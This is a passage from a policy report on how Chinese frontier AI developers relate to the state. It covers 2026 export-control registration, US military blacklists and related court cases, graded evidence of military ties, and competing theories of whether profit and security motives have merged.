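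The ministries' announcement describes registration as a declaration of information, with no test that an exporter has to pass. Some reports nevertheless called it an approval, and Stan quotes the account as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration did not open foreign markets to the company. Officials did immediately learn more about what the companies planned to send abroad, in MiniMax's case before it had released some of the models.

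The companies may also have benefited from registration. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes an unnamed stockbroking analyst as saying that some foreign customers had held back because they were unsure about the legal risks of Chinese models. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the legal boundaries were. Chinese media had good reason to choose favourable comments that week, but the claim is plausible, because a customer planning to build on a model for years would want to know that its developer is allowed to keep supplying it.

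Consultation closed on 15 November. There has been no known announcement since of a final list or of changes in response to comments. The registration duty lasts until the revised list takes effect, so it was presumably still in force in early December.

### Command or bargaining?

The draft is much milder than some options officials had reportedly discussed. In July they were considering limits on foreign access to the best models, open and closed. By October they had left online access unrestricted and promised quick licences for open-source releases. Those exemptions protect the companies' main ways of earning money and winning users abroad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the ministries had listened fully to the views of major companies before publishing the draft. That statement and the July meetings are good evidence that the companies had a chance to bargain.

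The evidence that bargaining changed the result is weaker. The July reports described options, and officials may never have favoured the harshest ones. Officials also had their own reasons to let exports continue. The spokesperson presented open-source AI as a way to promote shared prosperity, and promised extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has championed. A government that wants other countries to depend on Chinese AI would exempt online access even if no company asked for it.

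The controls were also partly an order. The ministries decided to impose them, required registration from the day they published the draft, and kept the power to widen the requirement by notice. At least one leading company, and apparently two, complied within a week. Even the automatic licence requires a company to report what it is releasing, and officials could later make the licence slower or harder to get. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, as saying such lists could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies, though officials would need to be able to refuse licences to do this.

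Most likely, officials decided whether to have a rule and the companies helped decide how much it would hurt them. Ant and Manus had no comparable influence once leaders had decided to stop a particular deal. Companies seem to do better when officials need their technical knowledge, or when the government shares their commercial goal, as it did with the H200 and selling AI abroad.

So far the export controls have required little more than paperwork from DeepSeek and MiniMax. Their quick compliance is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that threatened their business, such as one that stopped DeepSeek from publishing its best model or made MiniMax give up a large foreign customer. The ministry is not publicly known to have done either.

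## How closely do the companies work with the military and security services?

The armed forces, the police and the intelligence services can benefit from a developer's work without giving it orders. They can buy its products as other customers do, or download its open-weight models without telling it. US officials accuse several Chinese developers of knowingly helping the military. The public evidence is mostly government blacklists, leaks and purchase notices, and its quality varies a lot.

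### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has chaired a party commission that oversees it. The policy encourages civilian companies to bid for military contracts, do research with defence institutes and build infrastructure that the armed forces can also use. Local governments support it with subsidies and special industrial zones. Companies need a production licence to make weapons and a secrecy qualification to handle military secrets.

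In a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion was often more ambition than practice. State-owned defence groups protected their contracts, and secrecy rules made it hard for outsiders even to learn what the military wanted. Kania and Laskai also warned against assuming that every Chinese company takes part.

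Purchase records suggest that many private companies win military contracts. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 military AI contracts from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private. Their colleagues Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou later studied 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The top winners were still state-owned defence groups and their institutes, but most of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer companies with no obvious state owner. A subsidiary of the voice-recognition company iFlytek did especially well.

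Both studies cover only notices the military published, so they miss secret contracts. They are good evidence that the military buys AI from private companies, but much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most of the contract winners were far smaller and more specialised than Alibaba or Baidu.

### Two American blacklists

The US government has two main lists that accuse Chinese companies of military ties. They have different legal tests and different effects.

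| | Entity List | Section 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee led by the Commerce Department | The Defense Department |
| Legal test | "Reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that a company acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so | The company operates in the United States, and either has ties to named Chinese military, security or government bodies or is a "military-civil fusion contributor" |
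| Main effect | Sellers need a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology under US export rules | The Defense Department may not sign or renew contracts with it |
| Public explanation | A short reason | A short reason for each company |
| Review by a court | Very limited, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual procedure | Possible, but judges defer heavily to the department |

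The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. In its notice, the department said they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but it named no contract, military unit or product. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. WireScreen notes that Zhipu was the only one of the five leading start-ups on a US restriction list at the time. The department is not known to have removed Zhipu from the list since.

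The Section 1260H list is named after a clause in a 2021 defence law. The ban on direct contracts took effect on 30 June 2026, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later. American companies can still trade with a listed Chinese company, but the listing may deter them. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, warns clients that a listing also makes restrictions on American investors more likely.

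### What the June 2026 list says about Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) contains the current list and the department's reasons. Alibaba and Baidu were new to the list, and their entries have the same wording. The department describes each as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the agency that oversees companies owned by the central government, and as a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither entry mentions the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

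The department first listed Tencent in January 2025. Tencent's entry is one sentence, which alleges that the company is indirectly affiliated with the PLA. Tencent called its original listing a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. None of the other six leading developers, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, is on the list. Their absence does not show that they lack military ties, because the list covers only companies that operate in the United States and the department does not explain omissions.

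Congress defined "affiliated with" broadly, as "in close formal or informal association". The industry ministry regulates telecoms and internet services, so every large Chinese internet company deals with it. Alibaba sued in June, and *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) quotes its complaint: "A regulator is not an affiliate." Alibaba also said that it had no relationship with SASAC and held no military certification or licence. Baidu denied being owned or controlled by the military or contributing to military-civil fusion, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu rejects U.S. 'Chinese Military Company' designation as unjustified*.

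Alibaba is right that contact with a regulator is poor evidence of military work. The mapping company Geosun is on the same list because it received a military production licence, which is much more specific evidence. The department may have stronger evidence against Alibaba, since the law allows it to rely on classified information. But the published reasons describe ties to civilian agencies and identify nothing that Alibaba or Baidu did for the armed forces.

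### The court cases

A case about a drug-services company, WuXi AppTec, shows how little can lie behind an entry. In U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg examined the internal report behind the company's one-sentence listing. The report relied on three things:

- a 5.32 per cent stake that a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker supposedly held in WuXi
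- research with universities under a defence agency's supervision
- one study that a WuXi subsidiary conducted alongside a military hospital

The judge temporarily blocked the listing on 7 August because it was probably arbitrary. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, he found factual problems with all three grounds, the most embarrassing being the ownership figure. *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) relays a trade-press account that the department had confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. In an example with invented numbers, a fund of 1 billion yuan that puts 5.32 per cent of its money into a company worth 200 billion yuan owns less than 0.03 per cent of it. The department removed WuXi from the list in November but kept the right to add it again.

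AI developers could face the same problem. WireScreen traces 1.3 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company to SASAC through intermediate funds, and the law covers indirect ownership and sets no minimum stake. In principle, a small investment by a state fund could help put a start-up on the list even if nobody there had ever dealt with the military.

Other rulings in August were more mixed. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a federal appeals court accepted that the drone maker DJI had received help from China's "military industrial planning apparatus". The evidence was that China's economic planning agency had named DJI as one of 1,636 "national enterprise technology centres", which can get tax breaks and subsidies. The court thought the department had reasonably inferred that DJI received these benefits. A company can therefore meet part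 of the legal test for a military-civil fusion contributor by benefiting from ordinary industrial policy.

The court did not accept the rest of the case against DJI. The department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to the defence industry, so the judges sent that issue back to the lower court, which can read the classified version. Four days later, Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the department should have shown Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. Hesai stayed on the list while the department corrected this error.

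On 26 October a judge in San Jose stopped the government from enforcing a rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The ruling did not take Alibaba off the US blacklist, and there is no known decision yet on whether it belongs there.

### The evidence on each company

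The table grades the main public evidence. An official record is a contract, a tender or a public announcement by the organisations involved. An allegation is named if the accuser is publicly identified, and anonymous if not. An inference goes beyond what the source directly shows. US listings are official, but they count as named allegations because they record what the US government believes rather than what a company did.

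| Company | Evidence | Grade | Does it show knowing military or security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, 2025 | Named allegation | Alleged, without details |
| Alibaba | Section 1260H list, 2026 | Named allegation | No work specified |
| Alibaba | Leaked White House memo, 2025 | Anonymous allegation | Yes, if true |
| DeepSeek | Briefing by a US official, 2025 | Anonymous allegation | Yes, if true |
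| DeepSeek | PLA tenders that name its models | Official record | No, because buyers can download the models |
| Baidu | Joint laboratory with a defence institute, 2018 | Official record | Yes |
| Baidu | Military researchers' use of its chatbot, 2024 | Inference | No, according to Baidu |
| Tencent | Section 1260H list, 2025 and 2026 | Named allegation | No work specified |
| ByteDance | Agreement with the police ministry, 2019 | Official record | Yes, but for publicity |

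There is no comparable well-documented evidence about Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. The lack of evidence only weakly suggests that they don't work with the military or security services, because all three are young and two have not had to publish the kind of detail that a listed company does.

**DeepSeek** faces the most direct accusation. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond making its models freely available, and alleged that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutions and shared user data with the authorities. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. The official may well have seen intelligence that the public has not, but the US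 government has not published the evidence, and it was considering tighter controls on DeepSeek at the time.

According to a White House memo that the Financial Times described in November 2025, **Alibaba** supported Chinese military operations against targets in the United States and gave the authorities access to customers' data, and its staff passed on knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. The newspaper could not verify these claims. Alibaba called them completely false and suggested that the leak was meant to damage a trade deal. The memo's charges are far more serious than anything in the entry on Alibaba that the department published seven months later. Officials may have kept the best evidence classified, or they may not have trusted the memo's claims enough to rely on them.

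**Baidu** has a clearer link with the defence industry. In 2018 it set up a joint laboratory for command-and-control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. Both sides evidently knew what the research was for, though little is known about what the laboratory produced. There is much weaker evidence of a link from January 2024, when the South China Morning Post reported that a military university laboratory had tested its own AI with Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by more than 11 per cent in a day. The company said it had no business relationship with the laboratory and that the researchers could have used the public version.

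In 2019, **ByteDance** made an agreement with the Ministry of Public Security to promote the police on its apps. The company knowingly cooperated with a security agency, but this kind of cooperation has little to do with frontier AI.

**Zhipu** has sold installed models to Chinese public bodies and has sought government customers abroad. In June 2025 OpenAI, a competitor, said that Zhipu was working with governments and state-owned companies in countries including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. OpenAI argued that the aim was to establish Chinese systems in these markets before Western ones, though Zhipu also had an obvious commercial reason to look abroad. These sales are evidence that Zhipu serves governments, but they do not support the Commerce Department's claim about military modernisation, because providing a foreign ministry with a chatbot is not military work.

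### Tenders and downloaded models

In the June 2025 briefing, the US official said that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters later reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchase records, and reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek's models and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned weapons maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek.

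These tenders are good evidence that the military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but poor evidence that DeepSeek is helping it do so. If an army hospital asks for a server with a DeepSeek model already installed, a local IT company can download the model, install it and collect the whole payment, and DeepSeek may never hear about the sale. Even a large number of such tenders would mostly show that the model was popular.

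Meta had a similar experience. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had used an early version of Meta's open Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta prohibited military use in its terms but had no practical way to stop people who already had a copy. Few people would conclude from this that Meta was working for the Chinese military, and PLA use of a Chinese company's open model should not count as stronger evidence that the company is.

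A developer that knowingly served the military would leave different evidence. It might sign the contract itself, train a model on military data or send engineers to fix problems on a military network. The allegation that DeepSeek provided services to research institutions describes this kind of involvement, so it matters more than the 150 mentions, but no contract between DeepSeek and a military unit is publicly known. Any developer that publishes a strong model knows that Chinese and foreign armed forces may use it. That is a reason to include open-weight models in an agreement, but it does not establish why the developer published them.

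### What the work is worth

None of the companies publishes its revenue from the military or the security services. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI around 2020. That old, rough estimate is about 1 per cent of Alibaba's current annual revenue, so even winning every contract would have added little to the company's total. Military work could still matter to one of Alibaba's divisions, or help the company keep officials friendly.

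The same sum would be very important to a start-up such as Zhipu, whose annual rate of revenue in August 2026 was roughly as large. But Zhipu's accounts suggest a rough limit on how much of this business it has. A security agency would probably want a model on its own servers, and Zhipu took in only about 130 million yuan from all such installations, public and private, in the first half of 2026. Military customers could account for only part of that, though they may have mattered more in early 2025, when Zhipu still depended on installations. The total would not include work that a third party paid for under another name.

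DeepSeek earns nothing directly when a military unit downloads its model. If it also provides free support, as the US allegation might imply, money would not explain why. DeepSeek could be acting out of patriotism, under pressure, or in the hope of getting chips and official goodwill in return.

A paid contract is easier to explain, because a large customer that pays on time is attractive whatever it does with the product. American AI companies also sell to their armed forces. But a Chinese company with customers abroad can lose a lot of business by taking such a contract. WuXi earned about 70 per cent of its revenue in the United States, and its customers began cancelling contracts within weeks of its being blacklisted. MiniMax could lose far more from a blacklisting than a modest military contract would bring in. If it took such a contract anyway, that would suggest either that the state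 had pressed it to or that its managers expected the work to stay secret.

The companies' denials are of little help, because a company would deny having military customers whether it had none or was hiding them to protect its foreign sales. A signed contract would be much better evidence. If the PLA paid a developer to train a model above an agreed ceiling, the contract would prove that the state was behind the breach, even if the developer wanted only the fee.

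## Does the distinction between profit and security motives apply in China?

When an army pays a company to train a model, the company may be after the fee while the army wants a weapon. Some scholars doubt that profit and security motives are still this distinct in China, because the Communist Party has involved private companies so heavily in pursuing its own goals. Others think companies and officials still want different things and bargain over them. An intermediate view is that companies pursue profit until the party decides a matter concerns security.

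### The case that the motives have merged

Until about 2008, China had a familiar kind of state capitalism, in which the state owned large companies and directed credit to make the economy grow. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), argue that "party-state capitalism" has since replaced it. In this system, the party's political survival comes before growth, and leaders treat economic questions as security questions. The financial crisis had shown how much China depended on exports. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 and 2014 then revealed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

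By 2018, 73 per cent of companies outside the state sector had a Communist Party cell, under a rule that officials had once barely enforced. When share prices collapsed in the summer of 2015, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares to prevent a panic rather than to pick good investments. They eventually held stakes in half of all listed companies.

The other evidence concerns loyalty. In 2020, the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang received an 18-year prison sentence for corruption after criticising the government's handling of Covid-19 and calling Xi Jinping a clown. Pearson and colleagues also list dozens of foreign companies that apologised for political offences. The hotel group Marriott, for example, apologised for listing Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan as countries in a customer survey.

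*From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”* (Blanchette, 2020) makes a similar argument about how companies work together. People used to speak of "China Inc.", a group of mostly state-owned giants that worked with planners in Beijing. Blanchette's "CCP Inc." is a looser network of state, private and mixed companies, in which the line between public and private has blurred "to the point of irrelevancy". The main example is the state shipping group COSCO. In 2017 the government instructed nine other state companies to buy more than $1 billion of COSCO's shares to help it pay for 20 ships. A COSCO subsidiary also controls the Greek port of Piraeus, where Huawei won the contract to rebuild the computer network. *CCP Inc.*, a later report from CSIS, the US think tank where Blanchette worked, describes the network of companies as a well-resourced group of coordinated actors.

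If Pearson and colleagues are right, it should make little difference whether a developer is private. Its managers can be expected to anticipate what the party wants on important matters, and open conflict should be rare. Frontier AI developers are a fair test of the claim because it is limited mainly to large companies in strategic sectors and companies whose products have military uses.

The evidence shows Beijing's power over companies more clearly than it shows the companies' motives. Marriott presumably apologised to keep its Chinese customers, which is a commercial reason to obey a political demand, and Chinese companies may often obey for the same reason. Blanchette also concedes that a growing number of companies pursue their own aims, some of which conflict with Beijing's. The COSCO example concerns companies that the state owns outright.

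### The case that they remain separate

In *State, society, and market* (2025), Chen and Xu accuse much English-language scholarship of confirmation bias. They argue that researchers who expect to find an authoritarian state protecting itself highlight the evidence that fits and ignore the rest. Chen and Xu examined laws, technical standards and company policies on protecting children and controlling online content, and recorded who had shaped each rule and why.

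Researchers found that companies and the public had a good deal of influence on Chinese regulation. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules told providers to prevent addiction among all users, but the final version covered only children. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou helped write a standard on AI apps for children. Chinese regulation uses the neutral term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake", which other researchers count as a success for technology companies. Parents wanted tighter limits on screen time, and in 2021 ByteDance restricted verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on its video app Douyin.

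One of Chen and Xu's cases concerns a popular video blogger who pretended in February 2024 to have found a Chinese child's homework in a Paris restaurant. The police imposed a minor penalty for spreading rumours, but the big platforms permanently closed accounts that earned an estimated 20 million to 100 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu give a commercial reason for the closures, which is that advertisers do not want to appear beside a known faker. But the platforms may also have wanted to look strict to the regulators. ByteDance may have had the same mix of motives for its limit for children, because regulators tightened the rules on children's gaming in the year it was introduced.

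A related argument is that "the state" is too divided to have a single motive that companies could share. In the early 1990s, Kenneth Lieberthal and David Lampton popularised the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for a system in which ministries and provinces bargain over policy, each with its own interests. AI policy is still made partly in this way. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), reports that agencies competed in 2024 over which of them would run a Chinese AI safety institute. The result was an association of existing organisations, formally outside the government but reportedly under the planning agency, the NDRC. In 2023, a new data agency took over some powers of the internet regulator, which had focused on restricting data rather than putting it to use. The new agency's first director came from the regulator, perhaps as a compromise.

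Sheehan warns that such turf wars are hard to understand from outside and that parts of the account are informed speculation. If the account is broadly right, a developer can side with an agency that wants growth against one that wants control. Cheng and Lim likewise found that AI companies helped shape the rules they had to follow. This view predicts that companies will lobby, delay and sometimes win, and that the results will depend on which agency is in charge.

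The weakness is the choice of cases. Chen and Xu deliberately left politically sensitive subjects for separate study, and children's screen time is among the subjects least threatening to the party. Their evidence shows that party security does not explain everything in Chinese AI policy, but it provides little information about what a developer does when an official invokes national security.

### The case that it depends on the issue

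*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley 2025) combines the two accounts. Where growth and market incentives dominate, local governments and companies have a lot of freedom. Once the party classifies a technology as strategically vital, it takes control and makes companies, officials and researchers comply. Chips are the main example. In 2015 China set a goal of producing 70 per cent of the chips it needs by 2025, but it was estimated to produce only about 30 per cent in 2024. Local governments had been backing AI mainly for its economic potential, but from 2022 the central government took over more of the coordination, partly because US export bans had cut off foreign supplies.

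This account implies that a company, whether state-owned or private, will behave differently once an issue becomes a matter of security. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) helps explain why ownership might matter so little. It argues that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones.

Their best example of weak state control comes from the property boom. In March 2010, when bringing down house prices was one of the government's top priorities, the agency that holds the central government's companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property business, which was not their main trade. Nearly three years later, fewer than a quarter had obeyed, and many had expanded their property businesses.

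Private owners could not always resist the state. In 2009 the state-owned Shandong Steel took a 67 per cent stake in a private rival, Rizhao Steel, under a provincial plan to reorganise the industry. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, had objected repeatedly and had moved 30 per cent of the company's assets into a company listed in Hong Kong. Du's political posts were all in neighbouring Hebei province, and Milhaupt and Zheng suggest that a lack of connections in Shandong may have made Rizhao a target.

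Most large private companies cultivated political connections. The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest, and of eight of the ten largest internet companies, were current or former members of official bodies such as people's congresses. Milhaupt and Zheng call the result "capture", meaning companies win favours by aligning themselves with what political leaders want. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company has captured the state or is obeying it, because in both cases the founder sits in a congress and praises the national plan.

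These cases support the point about ownership better than the point about security. House prices and steel mergers would not ordinarily count as security matters, yet officials failed to get their way in one case and succeeded in the other. How hard officials were willing to push may have mattered more than what they called the issue. The evidence is also old. Xi has tightened the party's hold on state companies since 2015, so they might respond more quickly today to an order to leave the property business.

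### How the three views fare against the record

The table compares each view with known conflicts between AI or internet companies and the authorities.

| Episode | Motives have merged | Motives remain separate | Depends on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's cancelled listing, 2020 | Explains why Ant gave in, but not why anyone had to stop it | Explains the dispute, but not how one-sided it was | Fits only if online lending or Jack Ma's speech counts as security |
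| DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips, 2025 | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits badly, because chips were already a security matter |
| Manus's move abroad and sale to Meta | Explains the order to undo the sale, but not the move | Explains the move, but not the order | Fits well |
| Travel approval for AI staff, 2026 | Fits well | Fits badly | Fits well |
| User data allegedly sent to Claude, 2026 | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits well if the regulator stepped in over the leak |
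| Draft export controls, 2026 | Explains the controls, but not the generous exemptions | Explains the exemptions, but not the immediate duty to register | Fits partly, since companies could still bargain |

The view that profit and security motives have merged looks weak in several rows, but its defenders can explain each one. If a company obeys, they can say it shares the party's aims. If it resists and the state punishes it, they can say the punishment shows the party's reach. If it resists and nothing happens, they can say the party must have found the resistance useful or harmless. Because the view fits all three outcomes, it doesn't help treaty partners predict which one to expect.

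ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank, asked why Beijing needed so many new rules and fines to bring technology companies into line if no Chinese company is truly private. Defenders of that view could reply that the campaign of 2020 to 2022 was how the companies' interests were merged with the state's. That is reasonable, but it implies that there should be fewer such conflicts afterwards.

The view that profit and security motives are merged in China would be weaker if a developer broke a known security rule to make money, and stronger if one gave up a lot of money for the party's sake without an order, a threat or any prospect of reward. Anthropic has alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent it confidential user data, which would be an example of the first if true. The closest example of the second is the US allegation that DeepSeek willingly helped the Chinese military, but there is no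 public proof of this and there are no details of what DeepSeek got in return.

AI developers also don't fit the description of a coordinated group well. Other state companies bought COSCO's shares when the government told them to, but DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut prices to take customers from one another when Chinese leaders might have preferred them to save their money for chips.

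Good evidence supports the merged view's remaining claim, that China's leaders can intervene in any large private company when they care enough. But even *Party-state capitalism in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2021) describes the party using its power to discipline private capital, which implies that private capital still has its own aims.

By contrast, the view that motives remain separate explains the bargaining over export rules but not the companies' silence over the travel controls. A theory in which companies and society help to write the rules should also explain when they have no influence over them.

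The issue-dependent view does best overall, but it explains nothing if "security" can mean anything. Bartley notes that China's official concept of national security extends to culture, the polar regions and the deep sea, and that some observers speak of the "securitisation of everything". If analysts can label an issue a security matter after the event, they can always conclude that a company obeyed for that reason. The view is useful only if outsiders can identify when officials made their position clear and compare the company's behaviour before and after that date.

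It can even be unclear when state pressure begins to constrain a company. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait and check its data security first. Didi seems to have treated the suggestion as optional. The regulator opened a security review two days after the listing and fined Didi about 8 billion yuan the following year. Other companies have probably been more careful since, so a hint may now have the effect that once required a formal decision.

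DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on Huawei's chips, then gave up and went back to Nvidia's. This raises a different difficulty, because chips were already a security matter at the time. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to try, since Nvidia's chips might become unavailable, and a technical reason to stop. The official position apparently affected what DeepSeek attempted, but not its goal of building the best model it could.

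### Is the mixture peculiar to China?

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced models. US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, The Straits Times reported. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, which Anthropic had designed for the general public, after new safeguards were introduced. Mythos, designed for cybersecurity professionals, was still available only to some "trusted" US organisations.

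The American order went further in one respect than anything China is publicly known to have done to a developer's exports. It stopped foreigners from using two models at all, whereas the Chinese draft of October 2026 leaves them free to use Chinese models online. Anthropic presumably lost revenue, and its customers learned that they could lose access overnight. Someone who knew only these facts might conclude that the American developer was under closer state control than its Chinese counterparts.

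Other supposedly distinctive Chinese features have American counterparts. In 2009 the US government forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold rescue money, then took a 60 per cent stake. Milhaupt and Zheng cite this to show that the line between public and private can shift in any country. In August 2025 Washington acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, a larger share than Chinese government bodies and Tsinghua University together held in Zhipu a year later.

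Each country has also seen the other's companies as a surveillance risk. After the Snowden leaks, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering pointed out that nearly 80 per cent of China's backbone network equipment came from the American company Cisco, and argued that this made American surveillance easier. US officials later raised similar concerns about Huawei.

The larger difference lies in what a company or its staff can do when they disagree with their government.

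In China, where courts stay out of defence and foreign affairs, no frontier developer is known to have sued the central government over a security order. American courts do hear companies' challenges to the Defense Department. Early in 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Even Chinese companies have won cases against the department in American courts, as WuXi did in August.

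American courts offer much less protection against export controls, which the government used in June. Anthropic fought the Defense Department in public and in court, but it complied with the export order.

Chinese business journalists report in detail on valuations, shareholders and losses, and provide some of the best information on DeepSeek's funding. They seldom reveal confidential ministry orders. Most accounts of pressure over chips and travel come from foreign news organisations quoting unnamed people. American journalists can publish such information, but the US government also has ways to keep its demands secret. In 2007 it told Yahoo to hand over users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo fought the demand in a secret court, was threatened with a fine of $250,000 a day, and lost in 2008. Yahoo's involvement did not become public until 2013.

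**Resignation.** In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. In China, many programmers joined a 2019 online campaign against employers who had them work from nine to nine, six days a week. But there is no well-known case of engineers leaving a Chinese AI company in public protest at its work for the state. An engineer who did so might now also have trouble leaving the country.

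In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple's chief executive published a letter explaining why the company would fight the order, and the government withdrew the case after finding another way into the phone. Jack Ma's 2020 speech was much milder because he did not refuse to do anything, but it probably contributed to Ant losing its planned listing.

These means of resistance are unreliable in the United States. A company that depends on government contracts or export licences may decide not to resist, and secrecy can hide that there was anything to resist. But open resistance, such as Anthropic suing its own government, shows outsiders that the company and the government want different things. A Chinese developer that says nothing may agree with an order, resent it or have persuaded officials in private to soften it. This makes the motives of Chinese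 companies harder to observe than those of American ones, but it is a poor reason to think that they have merged with the state's.

### Firms, decisions and moments

The distinction between profit and security motives is a poor way to classify Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek, for example, fits both categories. It has reportedly trained on American chips against official encouragement and registered its exports within a week of a new rule. Ownership would not reliably show a company's motives either, since some state companies freely ignored the order to leave the property business.

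The distinction between profit and security motives is somewhat easier to apply to periods. The Carnegie Endowment identifies several years of light regulation after the 2017 AI plan. Developers were more likely to make their own choices then than they are now, when their senior staff need permission to travel. But every period contains both commercial and security-driven behaviour. In autumn 2026, Alibaba was setting cloud prices to win customers while some of its engineers were asking officials whether they could go abroad.

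The distinction is best applied to individual decisions. For each one, one can ask whether the company would have made it if the state had been indifferent, and whether officials would have pressed for it if it lost money. ByteDance would have cut its prices in 2024 whatever the government thought, while no company would have chosen to restrict its founders' holidays. These answers are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and some will be wrong, but they depend on facts about costs, customers and orders that people can check.

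Either profit or security could be enough to explain some of the most important decisions, such as Zhipu's use of Chinese chips. Publishing a model's weights can likewise both bring a start-up customers and spread Chinese technology abroad. The motive behind such decisions becomes clear only when profit and security would lead to different choices, for example if American chips became freely available and Zhipu had to choose.

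Foreign governments can affect how often profit and security motives diverge. Pearson and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which one government's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. In their account, China's leaders tightened their hold on companies because they felt threatened, other governments then restricted those companies, and the restrictions seemed to confirm the original fear. Bartley likewise attributes part of Beijing's tighter control over AI to US export bans. If other governments shut out a developer because they assume it already serves China's security services, the developer loses a commercial reason to refuse requests from those services.

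## What restraint have Chinese developers and authorities shown so far?

Chinese developers have signed several safety pledges, and at least one has delayed releasing a model it considered dangerous. Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, but there is no well-documented case of a Chinese authority stopping a company from training or releasing a model because of a catastrophic risk. Treaty partners also need to know why a company held back, because a developer that fears an accident may stay cautious after it gets more chips, while one that was only short of chips will probably train a larger model.

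### Pledges and what followed

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, to publish a plan for staying below that level and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

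Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic version in December 2024. According to AGORA's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, they promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and do safety research.

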